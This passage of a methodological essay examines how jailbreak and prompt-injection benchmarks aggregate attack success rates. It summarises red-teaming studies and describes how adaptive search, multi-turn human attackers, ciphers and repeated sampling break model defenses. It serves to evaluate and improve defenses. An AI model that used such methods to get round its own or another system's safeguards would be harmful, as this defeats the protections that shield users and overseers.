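A jailbreak benchmark can copy much of this design by fixing a set of methods, taking the maximum across them for each request, and, like RobustBench, keeping a separate column for stronger attacks that outsiders find later. It can also save computation by running each method only on requests that the earlier ones failed to break, but then the later methods won't have success rates for the full set of requests.

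The definition of an attack carries over less well from image tests to jailbreaks. In image tests, the attacker may change each pixel only up to a small fixed limit, which keeps the correct label the same. A program can then check whether the attack stayed within the limit and whether the model's label was wrong. A jailbreak can be almost any text, and a judge must decide whether the answer is harmful. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is not making progress, describes the problems in this research as less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones.

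RobustBench also keeps its test reliable by excluding classifiers that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimization each time they label an image. Such defenses can make standard attacks fail without making a model much more robust. A chatbot benchmark with the same rules would exclude most chatbots as people use them, because they sample their answers. Many commercial ones also sit behind filters that outsiders can't inspect. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) concludes that AutoAttack largely settled evaluation for image classifiers but that jailbreak research still has no equivalent.

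For the 46 image classifiers in Croce and Hein's main results, the union lowers robust accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the strongest attack, while the corresponding gaps for the language models discussed below are 18 points or more. Someone testing image classifiers could therefore report the strongest attack and lose little, but for language models, the choice between the strongest attack and the union can matter as much as the choice between two defenses.

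### Whether attackers choose the best method

The argument for worst-case reporting assumes that attackers choose their method, successful methods spread, and one success can be enough to cause harm. How well each assumption holds depends on how serious the harm is.

The first is plausible for anyone who can test methods before using them, but the best choice isn't always obvious. Luo and Han tested five attacks that an attacker prepares on an open model and then uses on another, with 15 queries per request. One of them, DSN, succeeded on 97 percent of requests to Llama 2 but 30 percent to Llama 3. Another, Adaptive, succeeded on 2 percent for Llama 2 and 100 percent for Llama 3. The five attacks average 32.6 percent on Llama 2 and 40.8 percent on Llama 3, but an attacker who knows which one to use can succeed on at least 97 percent of requests to either model.

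*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) measured how efficiently a non-expert can learn which jailbreaks work best. The attacker used bandit algorithms, which try one option at a time and gradually favor those that succeed. With 70 known jailbreaks and 9,036 practice requests, the attacker tried only one jailbreak on each request, while trying all 70 on every request would have taken 632,520 queries. The attacker then used the learned preferences on 1,239 new requests to 15 openly available models.

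Thompson sampling, the best of these algorithms, beat random choice by about 37 percentage points on average. Random choice succeeds at the mean ASR, so the mean understates the success of an attacker using Thompson sampling by the same amount. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the algorithm reached 49 percent success, while a template that does very well on most other models reached 6 percent. When the attacker could try five different jailbreaks on each new request, average success rose as high as 97 percent.

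These absolute rates are high partly because the requests were easy. The models complied with about 44 percent of them without any jailbreak. The comparison with random choice is more informative, but its main limit is that the algorithms did much worse without the practice phase. Practicing on a different model can help. Preferences that Shukla and colleagues learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave an 87 percent success rate on the 27-billion version, only two points lower than practicing on the larger model. But in a preliminary test, preferences learned on a small Llama model gave only a 21 percent success rate on xAI's Grok.

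An attacker may not need a bandit algorithm. They could use the same number of queries to test all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests each and keep the best. Shukla and colleagues reject this method because an unlucky order of requests can make it pick a poor jailbreak. They found an order in which the chosen jailbreak later succeeded only 5.1 percent of the time, but they had searched for an order that would make the method fail. With randomly chosen requests, 129 trials usually measure a success rate to within about 9 points, which is enough to tell a good jailbreak from a useless one.

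The premise that attackers will find the most effective jailbreak is strong for severe harms and weaker for mild ones. A person who wants help with a weapon has good reason to run a few thousand queries, or to copy the results of someone who has. Someone who wants a rude joke may try whatever prompt is at hand and give up. For a population of such users, a mean weighted by how often they try each attack is a better estimate of their success rate than the worst-case figure.

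### Whether successful methods spread

Jailbreaks do circulate. *Jailbroken* included four from a public website where people shared and voted on them. One succeeded on 75 percent of a first, smaller set of requests with GPT-4, but on none with Claude v1.3. The Claude result points to a problem with this premise, since developers read the same websites.

Luo and Han found a similar pattern with three famous templates that tell the model to play a persona. With five queries per request, none of the three succeeded on more than 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Without a template, 7 percent of requests succeeded on GPT-4o and 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4. The templates did worse than no jailbreak, probably because developers had trained the models against them. A method can therefore spread and stop working at about the same time. This doesn't apply to models whose weights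 people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update those copies.

How widely a jailbreak spreads matters most for mild harms, where the damage depends on how many people use it. A template for writing scam messages does little harm if one person has it and much more if 10,000 do. People tend to share one prompt that works rather than a procedure for trying twenty, which supports reporting the strongest attack. For severe harms, the case for reporting it hardly depends on spread, because a single capable attacker may be enough.

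### Whether one success is enough

If one answer can enable a disaster, the average number of successes is the wrong thing to measure. Rare failures are also hard to find by ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate attacker might find it directly.

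For a harm like an insulting poem, one success is nearly harmless and the total number matters, so a mean weighted by real use is the better figure. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that testing a spam detector against real spammers should look very different from testing the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision.

Even for severe harms, an attacker may need more than one successful request. Suppose an attacker needs correct answers to 20 separate questions and has no other source for any of them. If each question has an independent 60 percent chance that at least one jailbreak method works on it, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. At 95 percent per question it is 36 percent, and at 99 percent it is 82 percent. Reducing the union rate from 99 to 60 percent would then be a large gain in safety, although most requests would remain open to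 attack. The premise that one success is enough fits best when the attacker lacks only something small, such as one step that an otherwise competent person can't work out.

### Variation within one attack

The same questions arise inside a single attack, because most attacks have settings. A paper that reports one setting has usually chosen it from several. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a position paper from May 2026, propose two measures to report alongside the best result. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

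VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

where both rates cover all tested settings of one attack. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks, so it is union ASR with settings in place of methods.

They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, giving nine settings. The second attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target model a cipher, then sends the request in that cipher. They varied the cipher and the number of examples, giving 36 settings.

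| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean of settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The results are a good reason to publish more than the best setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 17 percent figure alone leaves out most of the requests that the attack can break.

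VSM has a weakness, though, because its mean depends on which settings are included. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded. Keeping only the six settings with the most successful type of cipher raises the mean to 65.7 percent and lowers VSM from 0.80 to 0.19, while Union Coverage falls only from 100 to 95 percent. By the paper's own definition, that type of cipher leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model receives the request in ordinary spelling after some examples. This type produces the best result on all three models. Without it, the best setting on Mistral-7B reaches only 28 percent instead of 81, and it is debatable whether the 81 percent measures a cipher attack at all.

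Maple, Kumar and Tapwal interpret the gap between the best setting and the union as a sign that different settings break different requests. The PAIR data also fit a simpler explanation, that the templates' successes overlap about as much as chance would predict, or a little more. On Mistral-7B, the three templates with one round each succeed on 19, 17 and 24 percent of requests. If these successes were statistically independent, the union would be 48.9 percent, and the observed union is 48 percent. With three rounds, the union would be 93.4 percent under independence, and the observed figure is 88 percent.

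The union also counts three runs per request at each number of rounds, while the best template's rate counts one. Running the best template three times would have been a useful control. If each run had an independent 69 percent chance of success on every request, three runs would break 97 percent of requests, more than the three templates together, but if the same 69 requests succeeded every time, the total would stay at 69 percent. The published rates don't show which case is closer to the truth, so some of the gap may come from extra attempts rather than from the variety of templates.

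### Objections to worst-case figures

One objection is that the union grows with the number of attacks. Ten independent methods that each break 5 percent of requests together break about 40 percent, and fifty break about 92 percent. A team that tests its defense thoroughly will therefore report a worse number than one that tests little. Strongest-attack ASR has the same problem, partly because the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high.

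This rules out comparing unions from papers with different lists of attacks, but not comparing two defenses against the same list. The union has an advantage over the mean here because it doesn't change when you add an attack that never works, or an exact copy of an attack whose outcomes don't vary. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks is not useful. Plotting the union against the number of methods shows such repetition, because the curve goes flat. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal publish such curves.

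A related objection is that the union can't separate defenses once it reaches 100 percent. This had already happened in *Jailbroken*, where the union of 28 methods was 100 percent for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on the smaller set of requests. Averaging the same 28 methods gives 31.6 percent for GPT-4 and 16.9 percent for Claude v1.3, a difference in how many methods worked that the union doesn't show. The union is still correct for an attacker willing to try all 28 methods, who could break every request in the set on either model. A company choosing between the two models needs a figure based on a smaller attack budget, such as the union of the best two or three methods, or the number of queries it takes to break half the requests.

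A more serious problem is the number of attempts required. A union of 20 methods with five attempts each represents an attacker who can make up to 100 attempts at one request, and some attackers can't. Goodfellow mentions that some have little time and that some services ban accounts for suspicious behavior. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so trying many methods can make the later ones less likely to work. An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid these restrictions by testing in private, so the union is more realistic for open models than for commercial services.

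The remedy is to fix the total number of queries and calculate the union within it. Luo and Han do this for the variants of each attack, but then rank defenses by the average percentage reduction in success over five attacks. Their recommended combination for high security reduces success by 97.4 percent on average. It could do this by blocking four of the attacks completely and reducing the fifth's success by only 87 percent. If the fifth attack had succeeded on every request without the defenses, it would still succeed on 13 percent. Reporting the success rate of the strongest remaining attack next to the average would show whether this is the case.

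Even a union over many methods is only a lower bound on the true worst case, because an untested attack, especially an adaptive one, may break more requests. The bound also assumes a correct judge. If a judge wrongly counts 2 percent of harmless answers as successes, independently each time, then with ten methods about 18 percent of the requests that no method really breaks will count as broken. If the judge is correct, a union of 5 percent proves that at least 5 percent of the tested requests are open to attack, but it doesn't prove that the other 95 percent are safe. The mean and the strongest attack's rate don't prove that either.

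## Human-written, automated and adaptive attacks in one average

The gap between a measured attack success rate and the true worst case depends largely on whether anyone tried to beat the specific defense being tested. Readers can't tell this from the name of an attack family. "Rewriting by a language model" can mean a stored prompt that a program wrote two years ago, the same program run with its published settings, or the program run after a researcher has given it a description of the defense. An average can therefore mix attacks that test a defense in very different ways.

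| Kind of attack | Reacts to the target's answers | Tailored to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Archived human-written prompts | No | No |
| Automated methods with standard settings | Often | No |
| Automated methods adapted to the defense | Usually | Yes |
| Live human attackers | Yes | As far as they can work out what the defense is |

Archived prompts are fixed texts, usually written against an earlier model. An automated method run with its published settings, such as GCG or PAIR, searches for a new prompt for each request but searches the same way whatever the defense. A researcher can adapt the method to a defense by changing what it optimizes or giving it more information, for example by feeding a filter's score back into the search. Live attackers are people who read the model's answers and change their approach. The stored PAIR and GCG prompts that Ubicloud reused count as archived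 prompts, even though programs wrote them, because they don't change during the test.

### Archived prompts and memory

An archived prompt can fail because the defense resists that type of manipulation, or because the defense has learned to recognize the prompt. Suppose a defense recognizes a share k of the archived prompts and blocks all of them, while unfamiliar prompts of the same type succeed at rate a. The archive then gives an attack success rate of

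(1 − k) × a.

If a defense recognizes and blocks 90 percent of the prompts (k = 0.9) and the unfamiliar ones succeed 60 percent of the time (a = 60 percent), the overall attack success rate is 6 percent. A defense that recognizes none of the prompts but limits their success rate to 6 percent gets the same score. Yet a new prompt would be ten times as likely to succeed against the first defense.

Many defenses learn from known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses, including four filters. Three of those filters are small classifiers trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Most of the 12 defenses address *prompt injection*, a problem related to jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against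 the user.

MetaSecAlign, one of the 12, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained against template injections. It allows an unusually direct comparison because Nasr and colleagues attacked both it and the ordinary Llama in two ways: with a stock template from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and with a search program that revised its text after seeing the results.

| Model | Stock template | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
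|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The training prevented six out of seven successful attacks that used the template, but only one in 25 that used the search. It did slow the search, which typically needed more than twice as many queries. Still, the template result greatly exaggerates the protection against anyone who can write a new prompt.

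### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Of the 12 defenses, three add text to the prompt, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, from gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red teaming. They tuned it to the defense, gave it plenty of computation, and checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

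Only two of the 12 defenses mainly address jailbreaks. On HarmBench requests, adaptive attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, and 98 percent against RPO, which adds optimized text to the prompt. The study is strong evidence that researchers have tested defenses too gently, but it provides direct evidence about only two jailbreak defenses.

Nasr and colleagues also warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original evaluation. A successful attack on StruQ makes the model print a set phrase, while a successful attack on Circuit Breakers makes it give a harmful answer. The rates therefore don't support a ranking of all 12 defenses.

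The team ran seven defenses on AgentDojo with the same underlying model, which allows a narrower comparison. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defense | Stock template | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
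| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The search succeeds against both MELON and PIGuard most of the time, although they seem to solve the problem when tested only with the template. PIGuard does best, but it nearly halves the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes, so some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much. The table isn't perfectly uniform, because when testing Protect AI, Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks that its filter made impossible.

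On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template and the search ranked the defenses similarly. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defense, so its results can't be used to rank them. The search succeeded there 75 percent of the time with no defense, 47 percent with Spotlighting and 81 percent with Protect AI. Spotlighting was the best of the seven defenses on GPT-5 Mini but the worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

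An average over the template and the search hides most of this. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduces the mean success rate of the two from 65 to 44.5 percent, or by about a third, although it reduces the success of the search by only 11 percent. If a test included nine templates with the same success rates as this one, and one adaptive search, the mean would fall from 37 to 8.9 percent, and a paper could report that MELON stops three quarters of attacks.

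Some of the difference between the template and the search comes from trying many prompts, and some comes from knowing how the defense works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent of the time with it.

The adaptive rates also have limits. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defense, not how much effort that would take, so a rate near 100 percent doesn't distinguish a defense that fails within minutes from one that holds for days. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results also don't mean that every safeguard fails against a determined opponent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, held up in FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

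### Human attackers and longer conversations

People can adapt without any special program, and an earlier study suggested that this makes them much more dangerous than standard automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers tried 240 HarmBench requests through a chat window, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could step in if a reviewer rejected the result. A language model finally checked the results to remove false successes.

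The team compared these results with six automated attacks at HarmBench's default settings, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. The comparison favored the automated attacks because it used their union ASR. Human attackers still achieved an ASR 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defenses for which the team ran both.

The fourth defense, CYGNET, was available only through its developer's service. Human attackers succeeded on 70.4 percent of requests, while the paper that introduced CYGNET had reported 0 percent for every automated attack. Li and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly because the setups differed. In their own data, CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defense, but human attackers succeeded more often against CYGNET than against RR. The ranking of the two defenses therefore depends on how much weight an average gives to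 human attacks.

It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from human skill. The automated attacks had one turn (one message and one reply), while people could hold a conversation. About 92 percent of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn. People could also change the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that limits people to one turn, which would separate the effect of the attacker from that of the conversation.

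Later work automated the conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, ran automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In its 2026 report on 15 models, Cisco found that additional turns don't always help the attacker. When attacks continued over several turns, success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast but fell for all three Amazon Nova models. Single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models.

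These gaps are large enough to matter even between models that look equally safe. In Cisco's single-turn tests, attacks succeeded 2.19 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74 percent against GPT-5.4. In the multi-turn tests, the rates were 11.16 and 24.68 percent. A test that labels its attacks "human" and "automated" should therefore also report how many turns each attacker had. Otherwise, a reader could attribute a higher success rate to the attacker being human when it came from having more turns.

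### Differences in skill between human attackers

A human success rate describes a particular group of people on a particular kind of task. The people in Li and colleagues' study were professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. In a separate experiment, they tried to recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. None had technical experience in biosecurity, and they found 30 minutes too short, so the team removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. They outperformed the union of the six automated attacks by 25.6 points, but their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench defenses.

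The differences are much larger in an open contest. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants and compared the results with those of their search program on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defense.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Adaptive search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
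| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The 100 percent figure counts a scenario as broken if any of several hundred independent attackers broke it, while the program had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped the program considerably. Compared one to one, the best person did slightly better than the program, and the other two people compared did worse. The results show that a crowd contains people who find attacks that one run of a program misses, but they don't support a general claim that people are better attackers than programs.

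A second way to summarize the contest, the share of all submissions that succeeded, gives very different figures. With MELON, it was at most 2.4 percent on every model. With PromptGuard, it was higher than with no defense on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. PromptGuard is a filter that only blocks text, so it shouldn't make the model behind it easier to attack. More likely, different people made the submissions, or they had learned what works. Nasr and colleagues mention that most submissions may come from beginners and from people who resubmit the same text repeatedly, perhaps with a script. The success rate per submission therefore reflects this behavior as well as the strength of the defense.

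Gray Swan's public arena has the same problem on a larger scale. In late 2026, its tracker listed 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 had at least one break, meaning a successful attack. Together they had made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8 percent) were breaks. Each user message counts as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message is recorded as nine failures and one success. This makes the rate lower than a rate per conversation would be.

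The totals appear under the arena's newest challenge, Hazard Hunt, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and probably describe it. They can't cover the arena's whole history, which began in September 2024 and includes 19 challenges and 147 models. But Gray Swan gives no dates beside the totals, and they cover 26 models while Hazard Hunt's ranking has 24, so the scope of the 2.8 percent figure is uncertain.

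Whatever period it covers, the 2.8 percent rate describes the people involved poorly. About 74 percent of them never broke a model, while the rest averaged 133 breaks each. If everyone had made the same number of attempts, those with at least one break would have succeeded on 10.6 percent of theirs; the actual figure could be higher or lower. Suppose experts who succeed half the time make 1 percent of attempts, and beginners who succeed 2.3 percent of the time make the rest. The pooled rate is again 2.8 percent. For a serious harm, the experts' 50 percent success rate is the main concern, and pooling hides it.

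An earlier contest suggests how good the best attackers can be. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long challenge in which people attacked AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent, across 22 models and 44 harmful behaviors. Yet one participant tied for first place with 924 unique breaks. If a unique break means one behavior on one model, there were 968 to find, and this person found about 95 percent. The participant placed fourth on speed, so presumably at least three others found as many.

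Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks models by the pooled rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on came first, with breaks in 1.45 percent of chats, or 1,636 in total. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark that the organizers built from the contest's data. The benchmark's attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time across all the agents they tested. The pooled rate is much lower because it includes everyone's failed attempts, while the benchmark draws on attacks that people had already found.

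The mix of attacker skill also changes over time, which makes it hard to track progress with pooled rates. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best attacker on the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first contest, some models broke within minutes, and the most robust ones usually lasted about a day. Attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and according to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, fewer people are both able and willing to do it. But the relaunched arena also has special challenges for beginners. If more beginners join the main contests, the pooled success rate will fall even if no model becomes safer.

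Organizers could reduce the problem by reporting the success rate of the ten best participants, or of the people who attacked every model. Nasr and colleagues suggest having everyone make the same number of attempts on each scenario. Some results don't depend on the mix of skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes another large contest. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in that contest and broke all of them. The presence of many beginners can't weaken that finding, because one successful attack by anyone is enough to show that a model can be broken.

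### What static suites are good for

A *static suite* is a fixed set of attack prompts that a tester sends unchanged to every model. Critics have good reasons to distrust it. NIST, the US standards agency, says that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets, and it recommends contests to bring testing closer to real attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's arena, says that a good score on static benchmarks can create "a false sense of security". Gray Swan sells security testing, so it has an interest in this argument, but Nasr and colleagues' results support it.

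Static suites remain useful because they take little time and money to run. A program can send a few thousand stored prompts in an afternoon. Even if only one person had worked on each request, Li and colleagues' design would have allowed up to 120 hours of expert work for a single defense. Few academic groups can pay for that, and nobody could repeat it after every small update. Static suites also make broad comparisons possible. Artificial Analysis keeps a live leaderboard for its safety index and can add new models as they come out, which would be difficult if each one needed its own team of attackers.

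Static suites are also repeatable. People get better with practice and contests attract different crowds, so a change in human attackers' success rate may have nothing to do with the model. If the prompts, settings and judge stay fixed, a change beyond random variation must come from the system under test. Static suites are therefore good for catching *regressions*, where an update breaks something that used to work. For example, a developer who adds a feature can check whether the model still refuses last year's jailbreaks.

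Cisco ran the same evaluation on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode off and on, and the multi-turn success rate was 44.83 points lower with it on. Cisco's attacks respond to the model's answers, so they aren't strictly a static suite, but as with a static suite, the procedure stayed the same while one setting changed, so the results can be compared. Averaging results from different contests could easily have hidden the difference or made it look like an effect of the attackers.

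Known attacks also still work on some important models. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defense already exists. A test of known attacks can therefore reveal serious problems if it includes the right ones. An archived prompt that succeeds gives the developer something specific to fix, but if it fails, an attacker may only need to reword it to make it work.

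A static suite can be hard to defend against. The benchmark from the 2025 agent challenge consists of attacks that people developed against strong models, and these attacks almost always succeeded when the benchmark was new. But any suite becomes less useful as developers train against it. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. This slows the process but may not stop it, since testing a model through its developer's own service sends the developer the prompts.

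Replacing old prompts with new ones makes the test difficult again, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. A tester can avoid this by running both sets for a while and reporting them separately. The old set then shows whether a model has lost protection it used to have, and the new set gives a better idea of how it handles attacks it hasn't seen. If the two scores were averaged, a regression on the old prompts could cancel out an improvement on the new ones.

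## How the number of attempts changes the ranking

The attack success rate against a defense depends on how many times the attacker may try each request, even when the prompts, settings and judge stay the same. If a request counts as a success when at least one attempt works, extra attempts never lower the rate, but they raise it more for some defenses than for others. The defense that looks better after one attempt can therefore look worse after ten.

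### From one attempt to K attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once rises to about 60 percent with 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective.

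Best-of-K ASR is the average of this expression over all requests, while one-shot ASR is the average of p. One-shot ASR doesn't determine best-of-K ASR. With two attempts, the expression becomes 2p − p², so best-of-2 ASR is twice the mean of p minus the mean of p². The mean of p² equals the squared mean of p plus the variance of p, so if two defenses have the same one-shot ASR, the one whose p varies more across requests will have the lower best-of-2 ASR.

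For larger K, the variance alone no longer determines best-of-K ASR, but the extremes are the same. Best-of-K ASR is highest when every request has the same p and lowest when each request either always succeeds or never does. If one-shot ASR is μ, best-of-K ASR can therefore be anywhere between μ and 1 − (1 − μ)^K. For a μ of 20 percent and a K of 49, the range is 20 percent to more than 99.99 percent.

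The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two defenses. Under defense A, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success on any request. Defense B always fails on 5 percent of requests and never fails on the rest. A ranks better after one attempt, but if attempts are independent, B ranks better by the third, when attacks have succeeded on about 5.9 percent of requests under A and still only 5 percent under B.

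| Attempts per request | Broken under A | Broken under B | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | A |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | A |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.0% | B |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% | B |
| 100 | 86.7% | 5.0% | B |

A is the better choice if the service suspends accounts after two suspicious messages, and B is better if users can regenerate responses without limit. Limiting retries would make A much more robust but wouldn't help B.

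Real models fall between these extremes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that one attack on an undefended Llama model succeeded on 49.9 percent of requests with one attempt and 95.0 percent with 100. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a long tail succeeded only rarely. If every request had a 49.9 percent chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have broken 99.9 percent of them. When attackers get many attempts, the ranking of two defenses depends mostly on the long tail, which hardly affects the single-attempt average.

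The formula assumes independent attempts with a constant p, and neither assumption always holds. For example, repeating a prompt adds little at a temperature of zero. An adaptive attack uses the results of failed attempts, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Measuring best-of-K ASR by making K attempts is therefore more reliable than calculating it from a one-shot figure.

### Repeated sampling mistaken for a better attack

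The best-of-392 comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced generation exploitation. This attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for it on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 percent for GCG.

Generation exploitation drew 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose one for the judge. GCG searched for 500 steps and then got a single response. A request with a 1 percent chance of succeeding per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the 58-point gap is poor evidence that generation exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the suffixes from its search.

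They also drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated attempts. On the 13B model, one-shot ASR stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but best-of-49 ASR climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The mean barely changed, but 49 attempts turned many of those small chances into successes. The two effects were harder to separate on the 7B model, where one-shot ASR also rose with temperature.

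*JailbreakRadar* gave its jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried the direct request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in *JailbreakRadar* had reached 88 percent on that model, and most of the others were below 60 percent.

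The 83 and 88 percent figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most answers. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. Still, unless the direct request also had 50 attempts, a best-of-50 result for a jailbreak is not evidence that its wording helps.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, 50 percent of the requests succeeded according to the Qwen3 judge, 80 percent according to a trained classifier and 100 percent according to a search for refusal phrases. An informal manual check found that about 42 percent succeeded, so some of the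 automated successes are probably false positives.

A success rate of zero with one attempt per request is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 25 of 50 requests each have a 3 percent chance of success per attempt and the others have none. A test with one response per request would have a 47 percent chance of recording no successes. With 100 responses per request, about 48 percent of the requests would be expected to succeed at least once. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less probable without ruling them out.

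### Attacks and models at equal budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked 11 attacks by giving each the same number of *target calls*. A target call is one response from the model under attack, including refusals, blocked answers and responses that an attack uses for preparation. Every attack on a hosted model needs target calls, and providers limit them. Outsiders can count these calls but can only guess how much computation a closed model uses.

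The study covered three sets of fixed templates, seven methods that use another language model, and an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request until a version works. All the target models ran at temperature zero, so Best-of-N gained from these changes, not from random sampling. The next table, which leaves out the templates, gives the percentage of 100 JailbreakBench requests that succeeded within each budget, averaged over five models.

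| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 60.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
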